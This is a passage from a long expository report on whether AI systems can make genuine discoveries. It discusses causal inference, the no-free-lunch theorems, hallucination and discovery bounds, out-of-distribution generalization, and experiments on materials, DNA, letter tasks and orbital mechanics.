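Felin and Holweg also argued that models repeat the wording of reasoning without reasoning. As a test, they pointed to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, puzzles that François Chollet designed so that memorized answers would not help. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on a harder second version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize, which runs the test, as reporting a score of 95.8 percent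 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those scores show reasoning about new puzzles, but solving a puzzle that a person designed with a known answer does not require overturning an accepted theory.

The claim about causes is more interesting, because data that predict well can give bad advice. Imagine a log of 100 glides in which the pilots mostly used a large wing on calm days and a small wing on windy ones:

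| Successful glides | Large wing | Small wing |
|---|---|---|
| Windy days | 9 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Calm days | 16 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| All days | 25 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

Someone who knows only which wing a pilot used should expect more success with the small wing, which succeeded in 68 percent of glides, against 50 percent for the large wing. But the large wing did better in both wind and calm. If the pilots had chosen by tossing a coin, and half the days were windy, the large wing would have succeeded in 65 percent of glides and the small one in 50 percent. Statisticians distinguish the probability of success *given that* a pilot used the large wing from the probability *if we make* the pilot use it. We can calculate the second probability from the log only if somebody recorded the wind and thought to take it into account.

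A person or an AI system that learns passively from such a log can therefore be wrong about causes. Both can avoid this by choosing the wing independently of the weather and recording what happens. Ordinary statistics then give the causal answer, because the learner's own choices produced the data. Prediction from data and reasoning about causes are therefore not opposites, contrary to Felin and Holweg. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes defining purposeful behavior as learning compact explanations of how outcomes depend on the interventions an agent chooses. A language model can also learn about causes from its training text, which includes many reports of experiments. How well it applies those reports to an unfamiliar situation is an empirical question.

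Some AI systems now choose and run laboratory experiments, so the claim that AI cannot intervene is true of a language model by itself, which cannot build a wind tunnel, but no longer of AI in general. The part of Felin and Holweg's argument that still applies to these systems is in a footnote. They regard formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and they credit the Wrights' success to picking the right three problems.

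Even there, a machine may not need the Wrights' conviction. A user can tell a model to assume that powered flight is possible and to list the unsolved problems, and the model can work from that premise while rating it unlikely. The model then contributes some of the theory and the tests, while the person supplies the contrarian belief and decides whether to keep paying for the tests after a year of failures.

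Felin and Holweg argued partly against Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), who expect AI to take over some strategic decisions. Felin and Holweg quote their claim that the training text already contains what a strategist needs, "including consumer preferences, competitor information, and strategy knowledge". That is plausible for a firm entering an established market, but less so for Haloid in 1959, because no text could have recorded what office workers would copy once copying was easy. Trials of AI advice to founders test this disagreement better than either side's general argument does.

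Felin and Holweg limit their conclusion to AI up to the time they wrote, and allow that future systems might replicate the reasoning they describe. Felin has since written about the step from prediction to decision, including a 2025 article with Mari Sako, *Does AI prediction scale to decision making?*, and a 2025 working paper with Sako and Hullman on "actor-specific decisions".

### Four obstacles to computing the future

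Other critics locate the obstacle in the future itself rather than in how machines learn. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can help founders only so far as it can cope with four linked problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. Townsend and Hunt had been more hopeful in *Entrepreneurial action, creativity, & judgment in the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), where they wrote that AI offered "novel solutions" to modal uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is possible.

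Actor ignorance means that the decision-maker lacks relevant facts, including some they do not know to look for. A woman who signs a lease for a café may not know that the city plans to dig up the street for a year. A machine that reads all council minutes has the advantage if the plan is recorded there, but she has it if the only sign is a surveyor with a tripod on the corner. Ignorance therefore limits machines more than people only where nobody has written the facts down and no sensor records them.

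Practical indeterminism means that nobody can calculate an outcome in practice, even if it follows from causes. Townsend and colleagues, in their study of Knight, trace this idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who pointed out that tiny differences at the start can produce enormous ones later. Suppose a product spreads by word of mouth from 100 first customers. If each new customer brings in 1.1 others on average, the thirtieth round adds about 1,745 customers. If each brings in 0.9, it adds about 4. No survey before the launch could reliably tell 1.1 from 0.9, whether a person or an AI analyzed it.

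Townsend and his co-authors connect the limits of AI to computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes that nobody can predict faster than by running them. Many processes are reducible. For example, the formula 100 × 1.05⁴⁰ gives the value of $100 after 40 years at 5 percent interest, $704, so nobody has to work through the years one at a time. Word of mouth in the simple example above follows the same kind of formula, so the difficulty is measuring the rate. An irreducible process has no such shortcut, so even someone who knows the exact starting point has to run it to learn the outcome.

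A short argument shows that some processes must be irreducible. Suppose a predictor can work out any program's yes-or-no answer in half the time the program takes. A programmer could then write a contrarian program that runs the predictor on its own code and gives the opposite answer. Running the predictor takes only half of the contrarian's time, which leaves enough to reverse the result. The prediction is then wrong, so no such predictor can exist. Nobody has proved that a whole economy is irreducible, but it does contain people who read forecasts and profit by acting against them.

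Irreducibility gives people no advantage over machines. A human brain cannot skip the steps either, and a computer can run many more of them in a second. Averages may also be predictable when details are not. No one can follow every molecule in a balloon, but the pressure is easy to calculate. When no calculation can predict the outcome, a founder can still run the process by opening the shop and seeing what happens. A machine can recommend this, or do it itself if its owner gives it the money and authority.

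Agentic novelty means that people do things nobody had anticipated, and so change what is possible for everyone else. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2025), in *Timeless Wisdom for Turbulent Times*, give the example of the smartphone, whose effects on banking, retail and the media few people foresaw. A taxi owner in 2005 could not have planned for competition from strangers who found passengers through an app. Such inventions surprise both human and machine forecasters. Devereaux (2019), in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, expects that as technologies replace one another faster, people will be able to predict less far ahead.

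Whether machines can produce such novelty is a separate question from whether they can foresee it. Townsend and colleagues, in their study of Knight, attribute the open list of possibilities partly to human free will. If agentic novelty requires free will, machines fail by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. But if it only means adding a possibility that others had not considered, a machine's results can be evidence for or against its ability to produce such novelty.

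The experiments that Felin and Holweg admire do not free people from these problems. *Pivot, persist or perish?* (Hunt, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) argues that a scientific approach helps founders when information is missing but obtainable, and can mislead them when the world changes unexpectedly. A small new firm deciding whether to change course on thin evidence may do no better than chance. The paper also quotes Jeff Lawson, the founder of the software company Twilio, who warned that perfect testing of web pages on users would turn every website into a porn site. Such tests would correctly measure what users click on, but a founder cannot learn from them what sort of company to build.

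Competitive recursion arises because a firm's best move depends on what its rivals will do, while the rivals are reasoning about the firm in the same way. In a simple example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best choice is 22, and if they have gone one step further, it is 15. The best choice depends on how many steps the other players take, which no player can find out by thinking harder about the game.

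AI can do well at this sort of reasoning, and Felin and Holweg mention its success in games of negotiation, alliance and deception. But those games have fixed rules and known moves, which markets lack. Machines also face a version of the problem that is less severe for people. If thirty founders ask the same model where to open a bakery, it may recommend the same underserved neighborhood to all of them, even though it can support only two. Felin and Holweg expect firms that share the same prediction tools to adopt similar strategies. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* discusses a related worry, that AI agents might search for profitable positions so fast that no profits remain. Firms can reduce the overlap by giving a model private data. Human founders copy one another too, but their choices usually vary more than the recommendations of a single model.

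### When ideas are cheap

In a commentary on *Are the Futures Computable?*, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) argue that, as their title puts it, *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. Two of them, Ramoglou and Chandra, have since worked with Qian Jin on a way to do so. *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarizes their proposal. They accept that AI can generate many new business ideas but think this makes uncertainty worse, because most of the ideas are not real opportunities and founders can't be certain which ones are until they try them. In their example, a founder spends a year and their savings on a health supplement because an AI's market analysis looked convincing, then finds that there was never any demand.

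A hypothetical example shows why abundance makes judging ideas harder. Suppose a founder accepts 90 percent of good ideas and 5 percent of bad ones. If 50 ideas in 1,000 are good, the founder accepts 45 good ideas and about 48 bad ones, so nearly half of the accepted ideas are good. If a machine produces a flood of ideas of which only 1 in 1,000 is good, the founder, with the same judgment, accepts about 55 bad ideas for every good one, so less than 2 percent of the accepted ideas are good.

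Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin reject what they call fatalistic views of Knightian uncertainty. They recommend that founders use rules of thumb suited to the particular market, an approach they take from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. They advise founders to widen the pool of ideas with AI's help, and then concentrate on eliminating the bad ones instead of looking for proof that one is good. They think people should lead the elimination, because people have a more realistic sense than AI of what is possible.

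That division of labor reverses the one in *Theory Is All You Need*, where people come up with the new ideas and AI is at most a sparring partner. Researchers could test the comparison it rests on by giving founders and AI systems the same untried ideas, asking both which will fail, and waiting for the results.

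## Do any mathematical results show that machine learning cannot discover?

Van den Hauwe believes mathematics has already settled what machines can find. If he is right, there would be little point in such a trial. Part of his case against machine entrepreneurs rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Van den Hauwe uses the no-free-lunch theorem for search, where a method looks for the best of many options, such as the most profitable price for a loaf of bread. Every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that AI can solve only special classes of problems, and that many real-world problems have no general solver. He also thinks that complex systems produce data from a new, unrepeatable distribution at each step, and that the theorem rules out any adequate predictive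 model of such data.

The version for learning is easy to check by hand. Suppose a founder knows how bakeries did in two neighborhoods and wants to predict how one will do in a third. Each bakery either succeeds or fails, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of outcomes. One rule predicts that the third bakery will do the same as the second, and another predicts the opposite.

| First, second and third bakery | "Same as the second" | "Opposite of the second" |
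|---|---|---|
| Success, success, success | Right | Wrong |
| Success, success, failure | Wrong | Right |
| Success, failure, success | Wrong | Right |
| Success, failure, failure | Right | Wrong |
| Failure, success, success | Right | Wrong |
| Failure, success, failure | Wrong | Right |
| Failure, failure, success | Wrong | Right |
| Failure, failure, failure | Right | Wrong |

Every rule is right in four of the eight histories. Once the founder has seen two results, two histories remain, one in which the third bakery succeeds and one in which it fails, so any prediction is right in exactly one of them. In general, if all ways of labeling the cases are equally likely, any two learning methods have the same expected error on cases they have not seen. For yes-or-no labels, that error is one half.

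The result depends on the assumption that all histories are equally likely. Under that assumption, even after a thousand bakeries in a row had succeeded, the next one would still have a 50 percent chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, quote an earlier description of this assumption as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Because the theorem assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything, it does not show whether machines can learn in ours.

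The result changes when some histories are more likely than others. Suppose neighborhoods tend to be alike, so that the history with three successes and the one with three failures each have a probability of 0.35, and the other six have 0.05 each. After two successes, the chance of a third is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05), or 87.5 percent. Over all eight histories, predicting that the third outcome will match the second is now right 80 percent of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 20 percent of the time.

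Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, assumes that all problems are equally likely in order to show that anyone who prefers one method to another must be assuming something about the world. He doesn't recommend the assumption itself. He thinks that replying that the world has some structure isn't enough, because the structure might favor the other method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since he gives no good reason for weighting all worlds equally. But they accept a weaker result, that any method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

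The theorem applies to people too. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of favorite methods. One chooses the method that best predicts data held back for testing, and the other chooses the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible universes, the second does just as well as the first. So if the theorem ruled out machine entrepreneurs, it would also rule out human ones.

Even if human judgment follows no fixed rule, that would not help the founder with the bakeries. Any prediction the founder makes, however informally, is right in one of the two remaining histories and wrong in the other. This holds even though, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, the theorems cover only well-defined procedures, and perhaps not everyday human or scientific reasoning. To do better, the founder needs either some information about the third neighborhood or a reason to think one history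 is more likely than the other, and a machine can have both.

The practical question is whether one learner's bias can suit a wide range of real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) study this question in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them. Almost all possible strings lack such a pattern. At most about 1 in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so an average over all possible data is mostly an average over noise.

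On real data, one learner biased toward simple patterns can work on many subjects. Goldblum and colleagues took networks designed to recognize images and gave them tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks still fitted the correct labels better than random ones. GPT-3, an early large language model, also gave much higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas, and even untrained language models showed some of this bias.

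This doesn't guarantee that future problems will also have simple patterns. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses why it is circular to expect induction to work because it has worked so far, since that expectation is itself an induction. People can't avoid this circularity any better than machines can.

The claim about unrepeatable distributions fails for a similar reason. If each event came from a distribution unrelated to all earlier ones, experience would be useless to both founders and machines, and nobody could be a skilled forecaster. Real markets change, sometimes abruptly, but the forecasting tournaments show that the past still carries information about many one-off events.

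### Does a machine have to model the mind?

Van den Hauwe takes his main argument from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. He summarizes it in two steps. First, any machine people build must run on mathematics that a computer can calculate, and this mathematics can fully describe only "logic systems", whose parts interact in fixed ways, as in the solar system. Second, the human mind is a complex system that keeps producing new elements and new kinds of interaction, and no known mathematics can describe it adequately. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

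The second step concerns *known* mathematics, so it cannot support a claim about what machines will never do. The conclusion concerns copying the human mind, but a machine may be able to discover something without copying the person who might otherwise have discovered it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials, that a mathematician found with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Finding it did not require equations describing a mathematician's brain.

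Computer programs can be less predictable than the first step suggests. Some programs are computationally irreducible, so even a programmer who knows every rule has to run them to find out what they will do.

### What a model can say about facts it has not seen

A more precise argument starts from a problem in sampling. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, of which 60 belong to species that appear only once in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at 60/1,000, or 6 percent. The reasoning is that if one butterfly is removed from the collection at random, the chance that no other butterfly in it belongs to the same species is exactly 60 in 1,000. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything not yet seen.

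Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models, which sometimes "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements. They considered arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed the training text contains no errors and at most one such fact per document. They also assumed the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, that share of real text.

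Real text keeps bringing up facts that were not in the training text, at a rate equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model must therefore generate unseen statements about as often. But the model cannot tell which unseen lunches really happened, and there are far more false lunches than true ones, so nearly all of its new statements are false. For at least 99 percent of training sets, the bound is:

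hallucination rate ≥ once-seen rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and the once-seen rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The bound assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Suppose a calibrated model learns from a million documents in which half a million facts appear exactly once, and there are ten million falsehoods for every truth. Its hallucination rate must be at least 0.5 − 0.00003 − 0.007, or about 49 percent.

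Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers reduce it by training models further after next-word prediction, which makes the models less calibrated. There is also no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as which of two numbers is larger, because it can learn the rule. Das and Srivastava's *Innovation* (2026) separates the theory's result that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its result that the rate is close to the missing mass. A version of the bound with weaker assumptions no longer implies any hallucination when the training text is large enough.

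Uzunoglu and colleagues show that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, discovery is impossible for any learning method, including language models. The chance that a given unseen statement is true is at most about e⁻ᵐ, where *m* measures how heavily falsehoods outnumber truths. If *m* is 20, that is about 2 in a billion. This follows because the assumptions remove every clue that could make one unseen statement more plausible than another. A person who had read only the same lunch reports couldn't guess next Tuesday's lunches either. Scientists usually have such clues. For example, a chemist who knows that calcium and strontium behave alike has a reason to try one in a compound where the other works.

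### A frontier of candidate truths

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore changed the assumption. They divided all statements into those in the training data, a vast number of arbitrary ones that are almost certainly false, and a small "frontier" of plausible candidates. Given the training data, each frontier candidate has a probability between α and β of being true. A discovery is a true statement that was not in the training data.

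A model that makes discoveries on the frontier also makes errors. If the candidates it generates there have an average probability γ of being true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every hallucination, a ratio that Uzunoglu and colleagues call the exchange rate between discovery and hallucination. The model makes one discovery per hallucination when γ is 0.5, and one for every nine hallucinations when γ is 0.1. It can improve the rate by sticking to candidates that are nearly certain, but these are also closest to what people already know. The formula is the ordinary odds of being right, so it also applies to a scientist's hunches.

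They then derived an upper bound on how much of a model's output can be discoveries. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, the expected share is at most:

β × (once-seen rate + calibration error + √(3 ln(3/δ)/*N*))

*N* is the number of training examples. The proof also assumes that frontier candidates and observed statements never fall into the same group when calibration is measured. With 10,000 examples, a once-seen rate of 0.1, β of 0.5, δ of 0.05 and no calibration error, the square root is √(3 × 4.094/10,000), or 0.035, so the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.0675. In at least 95 percent of cases, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output is at most about 7 percent.

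There is a lower bound as well:

α × (1 − ρ) × (once-seen rate − calibration error − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*N*))

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary and not on the frontier. With the same figures, α of 0.1, ρ of 0.5 and a large *m*, the lower bound is 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.054), or about 0.0023. The model should make at least one discovery in about every 430 statements. If the frontier exists and the model reaches it, the theory predicts discovery instead of ruling it out.

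The upper bound is also looser for a badly calibrated model, because the formula adds calibration error to the once-seen rate. In the example, a calibration error of 0.5 raises the bound from about 7 percent to 32 percent. Further training often makes models less calibrated, so the bound restricts a pure next-word predictor much more than a model that has gone through reinforcement learning.

More importantly, the bound applies to statements taken directly from a model, not to a search that uses a verifier. Such a search can still make discoveries when few attempts succeed, though it needs more computation. Even if only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a program that generates a million attempts can expect ten successes, which a proof checker or simulator could pick out.

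### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether models discover more when more of their training examples are one of a kind. They trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on entries from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. The test materials had formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. For each one, the model received the chemical elements involved, some target properties such as stability, and the crystal's geometry without the identities of its atoms. It had to give the exact formula.

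They defined rarity by chemical system, the set of elements in a material, so water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system. They built training sets in which the share of examples from systems that appeared only once ranged from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten percentage points. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and then on another 4,000 that included written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. The table gives the percentage of test materials for which gpt-oss-20b found the formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

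| Information given | No once-seen systems | 50% once-seen | 100% once-seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal geometry | 21.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Without crystal geometry | 13.9 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

The gain from rare examples was 6.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1) with the geometry and 6.7 (standard error 1.8) without it. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether discovery rose simply because training sets with more rare systems are more varied overall. They built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 systems and changed only how many of those systems appeared once. Discovery still rose with the once-seen rate. The relationship disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples three or five times. This repeated training also made the model less calibrated on the sets with many rare systems.

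On other materials from the November 2024 database, hallucinations rose along with discoveries, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, which differed more from the training data, discoveries rose while hallucinations fell. Almost everything the model generated in this second test was already new, so a larger share of discoveries meant a smaller share of hallucinations.

In the genomics experiment, the models received a stretch of DNA 200 bases long and a target for how its activity should change in three types of human cell. They had to name the single edit that produced this change in a laboratory dataset, including its position and the new bases. The models trained on 20,000 examples and then 4,000 more. A sequence counted as once-seen if no other training sequence overlapped it by more than 150 bases. Discovery again rose steadily with the once-seen rate for both models. Training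 on DNA alone did not enable a model to discover materials, but adding DNA examples with more rare sequences to the materials training generally helped.

These experiments support the predicted direction but do not test the bounds. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. The theory also describes a model that generates statements without a prompt, whereas these models answered detailed questions. After training with no systems seen only once, gpt-oss-20b still found 21.3 percent of the formulas, so rare examples explain only part of its success.

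"Discovery" also has a modest meaning here, because the models had to recover items that people had already recorded. A different material that met the same requirements counted as a failure, which may understate what the models can do. But the models were given the material's crystal geometry as a clue, which a chemist looking for an unknown material would not normally have. The items were new cases or new combinations of known elements and bases. None of the tests required a new concept, and people set all the questions.

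### Uses that nobody can list

The frontier in this theory is part of a fixed set of statements. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economics for a creative world*, argue that no such set exists for an economy. Physicists can say in advance which quantities describe a group of planets, such as positions and momentums, and call the set of all possible values a phase space. In an economy, new goods keep changing what there is to measure, so nobody can write down equations for its whole future.

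One of Koppl and colleagues' examples is BookScan, a Japanese company. Its founder, Yusuke Ohki, had 2,000 books cluttering his apartment, so he scanned them into his iPad and then built a business doing the same for other people. Apple probably didn't design the iPad with crowded Tokyo apartments in mind. Koppl and colleagues compare this to the evolution of the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking but also gives a new kind of worm or bacterium a place where it could live. They use Kauffman's phrase "the adjacent possible" for what can come next from a given state, and argue that each innovation changes it.

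They apply the same reasoning to a screwdriver. Today we can list "antenna for a short wave radio" among its uses, but no one could have done so in 1850 without anticipating radio. They argue that its uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them all or provide a general way to find a new one. They were criticizing economic models, but Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman later applied a version of this argument to AI.

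The argument holds for a model that can only adjust a fixed list of variables. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), a review with prose generated by a language model, gives the example of financial risk models before 2008, which left out simultaneous mortgage defaults in different regions. A system that writes text or programs isn't limited this way, because it can describe a new variable and add it to a model.

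A simple algorithm can list every use that anyone could ever describe. It prints all strings of one character, then all strings of two, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length. This works even if the uses themselves have no natural order, because their descriptions can be ordered. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the 20-character string "use it as an antenna" appears within roughly the first 4 × 10²⁸ strings. That phrase would not have explained much in 1850, but a longer string on the same list contains a complete introduction to radio. A similar list contains every possible computer program.

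Such a list is useless in practice. At a billion strings per second, a computer would take more than a trillion years to reach the antenna, and nothing on the list would mark it as a good idea. The hard part is therefore reaching promising candidates early and recognizing the valuable ones. Koppl and colleagues come close to this point when they cite the economist Ulrich Witt, who holds that no algorithm can replace the "interpretive operation" of separating combinations that make sense from those that don't. But Witt's claim is about what machines can recognize, and Koppl and colleagues' argument about unlistable uses doesn't prove it.

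Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no program can infallibly pick out all the useful programs. But a discoverer doesn't need to be infallible, and nobody has shown that people can do what Turing proved impossible for machines. The physicist Roger Penrose used a related theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue in 1989 that a mathematician's insight goes beyond computation. His argument requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is free of contradictions, which they cannot guarantee.

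In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, Devereaux and Koppl (2024) argue that the limit on foresight is general: no observer inside a system that keeps producing new possibilities can have a complete and correct theory of it. They also argue that random, rule-of-thumb or aesthetic searches can produce as much knowledge in such a system as logical ones. Computers are good at random search, so this gives people no special advantage.

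What people can recognize also depends on what already exists. Koppl and colleagues, including Felin, write that powered flight entered the adjacent possible once engines became light and powerful enough, and that by 1900 it "seemed clear to many would-be innovators" that such engines could go on wings. This fits poorly with Felin and Holweg's later claim that no rational Bayesian should have believed in flight. Similarly, nobody in 1850, with or without a computer, could have checked whether a screwdriver would work as an antenna. Once radios existed, anyone could attach a screwdriver to a receiver and listen, and a machine connected to the receiver could run the same test.

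## How far do trained models generalize beyond their training data?

No theorem settles whether machines can discover, so experiments have to show how far trained models generalize beyond their data. By the exact geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation, almost every modern model extrapolates, although critics often say that models only interpolate between their training examples. But these definitions are a poor measure of novelty.

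### Inside and outside the hull

A model that predicts rent from size alone, trained on apartments of 40 to 120 square meters, interpolates when it prices one of 80 square meters and extrapolates when it prices one of 200. With several quantities, the usual test for extrapolation is whether the new case lies outside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For two quantities, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart. If the data contain small old apartments, large old ones and large new ones, a small new apartment can lie outside the hull even though its size and age are both within the range of the data.

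As the number of features grows, almost every new data point falls outside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose a dataset describes 1,000 apartments by 1,000 unrelated features. A new apartment is outside the hull if it scores higher or lower than all the others on even one feature. The chance of this is 2/1,001 for any given feature, and 1 − (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, for at least one of the 1,000.

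In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them. For 100 dimensions that is 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. They found the same pattern in real images and in the numbers a trained network uses to summarize an image. When they compared images on 10 of the network's 512 numbers, at least 90 percent of new images lay inside the hull. With 30 numbers, only 14 percent of new handwritten digits and at most 1 percent of new photographs did.

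According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), all the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lie outside the convex hull of the training set (the set of all weighted averages of the training images), but not very far outside it. Networks classify these images well, which shows that a model can be right about a case outside the hull, but not that it can extrapolate far.

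The hull also differs from the training distribution. The new photographs in these tests lay outside the hull, but they were ordinary cases from the same collections as the training photographs. Conversely, if every apartment in the training data measured either 40 or 120 square meters, an 80-square-meter apartment would lie inside the hull but be unlike any in the data.

### New in what respect?

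A case can resemble the training data in some respects and differ in others, so "out of distribution" means little unless we specify what has changed. For example, an X-ray from a different hospital may show a disease the model was trained on but come from an unfamiliar type of machine. It may also show a new disease, even if the machine is familiar. A model might handle either of these changes but fail on the other.

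*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests that each withheld a whole group of materials from training. In one series, the researchers removed every compound containing a particular element, trained models on the rest, and had them predict the formation energies of the removed compounds. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Their best model, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of linked atoms, scored above 0.95 for 85 percent of the elements. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so for 68 percent.

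The models could do this because their input described each atom by properties such as its row and column in the periodic table, so a model that has never seen bromine can draw on chlorine and iodine, which are directly above and below it. A language model that received each element only as a token did worst in most of these tests, although it predicted randomly chosen materials well. How new an element is to a model therefore depends partly on how people describe the element.

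Removing all crystals of one symmetry type from the training data was an even easier test, because a slight distortion can move a crystal from one type to another, so near copies of the missing crystals remained. Li and colleagues conclude that most supposed out-of-distribution tests measure interpolation. By interpolation they mean that the training data cover the test region well, whether or not it lies inside the data's convex hull.

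Some tests were hard, and R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine. The errors were mostly systematic, so a model could still be useful for ranking compounds. For oxygen, the best model's predictions were too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. On the hard tests, more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made results worse. A developer who tested only the easy cases would therefore overestimate both how well a model generalizes and how much a larger one would help.

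### Two operations on letters

It is hard to know what is new to a large language model because nobody can check all of its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer, a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning.

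In tests by Zhao and colleagues, models solved every problem that used a pair of operations from the training data. When the models were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, moving the first letter twice, only 0.01 percent of their solutions were right, although every intermediate string was correct. Every training problem that began with moving a letter then required replacing the letters, so the models had probably learned that sequence instead of two separate operations. When the test included an operation absent from training, no solution was right.

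The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Models that were trained on one order and tested on the other got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong. Their written reasoning therefore did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

Small changes of other kinds also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. But models quickly learned to handle the missing kinds of examples after further training in which those examples made up about 0.015 percent of the data.

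Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on a model's error under new conditions. The limit rises with the distance between the training and test distributions, but it cannot explain these failures. If the largest possible error is 1 and the two distributions do not overlap, the limit is at least 2, which every model satisfies.

The experiment shows that a model can master two operations and still be unable to combine them in a new way. It is weaker evidence about models with broader training. With only three pairs to learn, memorizing each pair works as well as learning that any operation can follow any other. With hundreds of operations, the general rule would be much shorter to learn than all the separate pairs.

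### Orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides. Force was a new concept in this report's sense, so the step from Kepler to Newton is a good test of whether prediction leads to discovery.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples.

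The predicted forces were poor. To find the law of gravity implied by the predictions, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not involve distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

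The general method, called an inductive bias probe, trains a model on many small, artificial tasks that depend only on the true state of a system, then checks whether the model treats similar states alike on inputs it was not trained on. In the board game Othello, models that almost always chose legal moves still reconstructed the board wrongly. The wrong boards often allowed the same next moves as the real one, so the models had kept the information needed to predict a move and lost much of the rest. Even this partial knowledge was useful, since training on Othello moves beforehand raised one model's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent on the task of telling which color had more pieces.

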